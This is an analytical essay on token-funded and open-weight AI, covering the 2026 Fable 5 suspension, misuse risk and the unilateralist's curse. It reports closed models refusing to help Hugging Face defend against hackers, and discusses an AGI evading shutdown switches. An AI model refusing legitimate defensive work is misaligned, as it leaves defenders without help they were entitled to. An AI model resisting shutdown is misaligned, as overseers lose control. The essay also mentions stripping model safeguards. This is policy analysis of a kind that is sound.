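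The government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Fable 5 became widely available again, but that only US organisations with government approval could use Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had raised the alarm after finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let it discover software flaws and potentially exploit them. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find.

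This supports Naam's fear. A government removed a model that, by Anthropic's account, served hundreds of millions of people, and it did so within hours and without giving detailed reasons. A more ruthless government could use the same power to silence its opponents or keep the best AI for itself. In the same month, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the government had approved, and OpenAI complied.

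Cryptoast's *Blocage des modèles d'Anthropic* reports that Bittensor's token rose 30% to $283 within 12 hours, and that Zach Pandl, head of research at the crypto investment firm Grayscale, expected demand for decentralised alternatives. But it adds that Bittensor is not strictly a model provider. Its best-known model, Covenant-72B, was not a substitute for Fable 5.

The more practical alternatives came from Chinese companies that publish their models' weights. Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* says the American government's unpredictable decisions on access were encouraging people to adopt these models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, use of American models grew by two-thirds between May and June, while use of Chinese ones tripled. The Chinese models are also much cheaper, so the suspension can explain only part of their faster growth.

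In July, 25 companies signed a letter defending open weights, and others soon joined them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, notes that Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory that had not signed, though it had made the same argument on its own behalf in June. The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic's June statement accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models and asked for a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Such a process would limit abuse while preserving the ability to shut a model down.

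That switch would have been valuable if Fable 5 had been as dangerous as officials feared. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order would have achieved very little.

### Misuse and open weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by over 100 experts, finds that attackers can remove an open model's safeguards much more easily than a closed model's. Websites that host models can delete a dangerous one, which deters casual users, but determined attackers can keep copies or find them elsewhere. Attackers can also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

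Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for people without those skills to download. For the very largest models, they expect the danger to come mainly from well-resourced attackers, since few others have the hardware. They recommend treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Some of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, so the recommendation goes against their employer's commercial interest.

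Removing dangerous material from the training data is the most durable safeguard so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added later, though the model may also lose some useful abilities. Removal cannot stop a user from giving the finished model the missing information. Training a model to forget dangerous material is much less reliable. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated the best of these methods.

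Specialised biological AI tools may be a more immediate worry than chatbots. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the expert assessment, says that 23% of the highest-performing tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those are fully open-source. Only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards.

The evidence from actual incidents is more mixed. Naam observes that many current cyberattacks use closed commercial models whose safeguards the attackers have bypassed. When hackers attacked Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, closed models refused to help it because of their safeguards. It then defended itself with Z.AI's open model GLM, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which reports an analysis by the research firm RedMonk.

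This is a single, second-hand account, but it shows that safeguards can obstruct defenders too. Incident reports aren't enough to determine how much harm open models do, because the models' developers can't see how people use them on their own computers. A company that runs its model as a service can at least look for abuse. Anthropic, for example, kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards.

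Researchers often judge a model release by its *marginal risk*, the danger it adds to what people can already do. By that standard, Covenant-72B and Dobby probably added almost none, since stronger open models were already available. But judging releases one at a time can miss how small risks add up. If each of 20 releases raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, each might look acceptable, but together they would add two percentage points.

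### Misalignment

Most of the eight cases don't change how developers train a model or how they test it for dangerous goals. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B were trained to predict text, as other language models are. Bittensor pays for whatever a subnet's owner decides to measure, and the Alliance's votes have never concerned a model's behaviour. Deposits apply to agents that are already trained. Sentient did change a model's values, but its own researchers did this with ordinary further training.

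Hyperon could be an exception if Goertzel's team can make it work at scale, but the benefit would come from its architecture and not from a token.

Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes loss of control more likely, so they left that risk out of their framework. But their finding compares open models with closed ones, and doesn't cover the further problem of a network designed so that nobody can switch it off. It is also based on current models and may not hold for much more capable ones.

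Openness makes two kinds of accident harder to control. Further training on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. A flaw in a popular open model also spreads to every product built on it, and no one can make every developer install a correction. On the other hand, outside researchers need a model's weights for some of the most useful work on how models think. Pluralis's plan would give up much of this research benefit, because nobody would hold the complete model.

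A DAO might also have trouble keeping a dangerous discovery secret. Clifton and colleagues imagine a DAO whose researchers find a technique that could lead to AGI. Members would need to know about the technique to vote sensibly on whether to continue, and any of them could leak it, whereas fewer people could leak it from a small laboratory.

Clifton and colleagues also doubt that anyone could shut down an AGI, even one running on a single company's servers. If they are right, the no-off problem matters less for a superintelligence, which might evade any switch, than for an AI that is dangerous but not yet capable enough to resist shutdown, when a shutdown would also do the most good.

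### Racing

Token projects could slow the race if they replaced the leading companies or persuaded them to cooperate, but so far they have done neither. In March 2026, Bittensor issued new tokens worth about $1.2 million a day, or roughly $440 million a year, and this money pays for 128 competitions. A single frontier training run may cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The projects generally don't aim to slow the race either. The Alliance advertised that its merger would speed it up, and Goertzel would double every developer's speed if he could.

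Free models from larger developers do affect the race. Mint describes Anthropic and OpenAI as having to sprint to stay a few steps ahead of companies that give their models away. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #4* includes a similar argument that the leading laboratories have to keep training stronger models to protect their businesses from open rivals and from one another. It also reports that a more capable version of Mythos finished training while the public had no access to the existing one. Blocking a release therefore does not necessarily slow development.

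Competition from free models could instead make the race less profitable. If customers can get nearly the same thing for nothing, investors have less reason to pay for the next large training run. There is little sign of this yet. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights. But closed providers took 96% of the revenue from models there between May and September 2025, the latest period for which the article gives a figure.

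A successful token network would probably add to this pressure. It would be one more competitor, and its token holders would profit if it caught up.

### The unilateralist's curse

Spreading control also increases the number of people who could make a fatal mistake, even if they all mean well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all want what is best for the world and can each take an action that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, the action happens more often than it should, because it takes only one person who is too optimistic about it.

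Suppose 20 independent groups each have a model that would cause a catastrophe if anyone released it. On some scale, the release would do 100 units of harm. Each group estimates its value, but with random errors that have a standard deviation of 61 units. A group releases the model only if it expects the result to be good, which requires an error of more than 100 units in the optimistic direction. The chance of that is about 5%. The chance that at least one of the 20 groups makes such an error is

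1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

None of the groups is reckless, and 19 out of 20 would usually make the right decision, but the outcome depends on the most optimistic group.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, which discourages people from acting alone on their own judgement. In this example, even a weak version that required two groups to judge a release safe would cut the chance of release to 26%. Requiring three would cut it to about 8%. These figures assume that the groups make errors independently. If all 20 relied on the same faulty safety test, they would tend to be wrong together, and a second opinion would add little.

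A DAO could apply this principle through token votes, since its members have to agree before they act. A vote would prevent an over-optimistic minority inside the network from acting alone, but one holder with most of the tokens could still decide everything. Voting also stops working as a control once the weights are public. Every participant in Covenant-72B's training held a full copy, so any one of them could have released it early. Pluralis's design is better in this respect because nobody could release the model without collecting all the pieces.

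Buterin's pause has the same problem in reverse, since a mistake by any one of the three bodies is enough to stop the machines when they should keep running. This is easier to accept because people can restart them.

The curse does not show that a single controller is safest, because that controller might become a tyrant. For a rough comparison, suppose a single controller is as likely as each of the 20 groups to release a fatal model by mistake. Suppose also that tyranny would be as bad as a fatal release, and that spreading control would completely prevent tyranny.

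| Chance of a fatal release by each group | Chance that at least one of 20 does it | Spreading control is safer if the chance of tyranny exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 62% |
| 1% | 18% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2% |

Naam's position makes sense in the bottom row, where each additional group adds very little danger. Somebody who expects AGI to be hard to align or easy to turn into a weapon is closer to the top row and should want far fewer groups. The table overstates the benefits of decentralisation, because a network in which a few people hold most of the tokens would not rule out tyranny.

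*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that acting without permission is usually beneficial, and quotes Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history does not clearly support conformity. Luther is a good example, since he acted without the Church's consent. History is a weaker guide to mistakes that would kill everyone, because no such mistake has happened.

### When defenders gain more

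The 64% figure leaves out people who could use the same technology for protection. In the example, they would need to cut each group's chance of causing a catastrophe from 5% to about 0.26% to bring the total risk from twenty groups back to 5%, the original risk from one. That roughly twentyfold reduction may be realistic for some threats but not others.

Software is the most favourable case. An AI that finds a flaw in a program can help the developer fix it, and one fix can protect every user who installs it. Naam expects defence to win in the long run, though he thinks intrusions will get worse first because attackers adapt faster. Broad access helps most when many people have to fix their own systems, as Hugging Face did.

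Defence is harder in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage there and that AI may increase it. A laboratory might use an open model to design a vaccine quickly, but people still have to test, manufacture and distribute it while the disease spreads. Buterin's air filters would help if enough buildings had them before an attack.

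Equal access may not be good enough even in software. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers it better for attackers and defenders to have the same model than for attackers to have the stronger one, but he wants defenders to have the advantage. A developer can give them one through a *staged release*, in which trusted defenders get access before everyone else. Z.AI let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then gave other customers access through its servers, and published the weights last.

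A token network could do the same only if somebody could withhold the model until the defenders were ready. That is difficult when anonymous participants have the weights throughout training. A network like Pluralis's could withhold its model, but its shareholders would lose income during the delay.

Whether broad access is a reasonable risk also depends on how bad a single failure would be. It is reasonable when people can recover from an attack and learn from it, because having many defenders can reduce the total harm even if some attacks succeed. If a single successful attack would cause irreversible harm, defenders have to stop every attempt, which makes broad access a poor risk to take.

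### What tokens add to ordinary open release

Anyone can already download models that are not far behind the best. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* describes a December 2026 comparison by Sebastian Raschka, a language model research engineer. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, scored 337 on an index of AI ability, 93 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached that score. The gap to the most capable AI is probably larger, because the comparison only covers public models and companies may use stronger ones internally.

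Covenant-72B, by contrast, came out in 2026 and performed about as well as a model from 2023. Token-funded training has so far added very little to the good or harm that people can do by downloading open models.

Networks could make more difference by running models. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended set-up needs at least 64 AI processors, so most people who download it cannot run it. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top one on a standard index, and the best that fits on a single processor scores 23 points below.

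A token network could pool many owners' hardware to run the largest models. Companies already sell access to such models, so most customers would gain little from the network. It would appeal most to people those companies refuse to serve, who might include dissidents, users in countries under sanctions and criminals. A company can close an abusive customer's account or obey a court order, while a permissionless network might have nobody who can do either across the whole system. The risk of misuse could therefore rise even if the network never trained a model of its own.

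Tokens would matter more if companies stopped publishing the weights of their best models, and there are some signs that this is happening. @IT reports that Meta has moved from its open Llama models to a closed model, Muse Spark, that Moonshot has tightened its licence terms, and that Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest open model. Developers also tend to wait longer before publishing weights, increasingly for commercial reasons. A network that could pay for training by selling tokens would not depend on any of these companies, but matching even today's open models would take far more computing power than Covenant AI or Pluralis has yet assembled.
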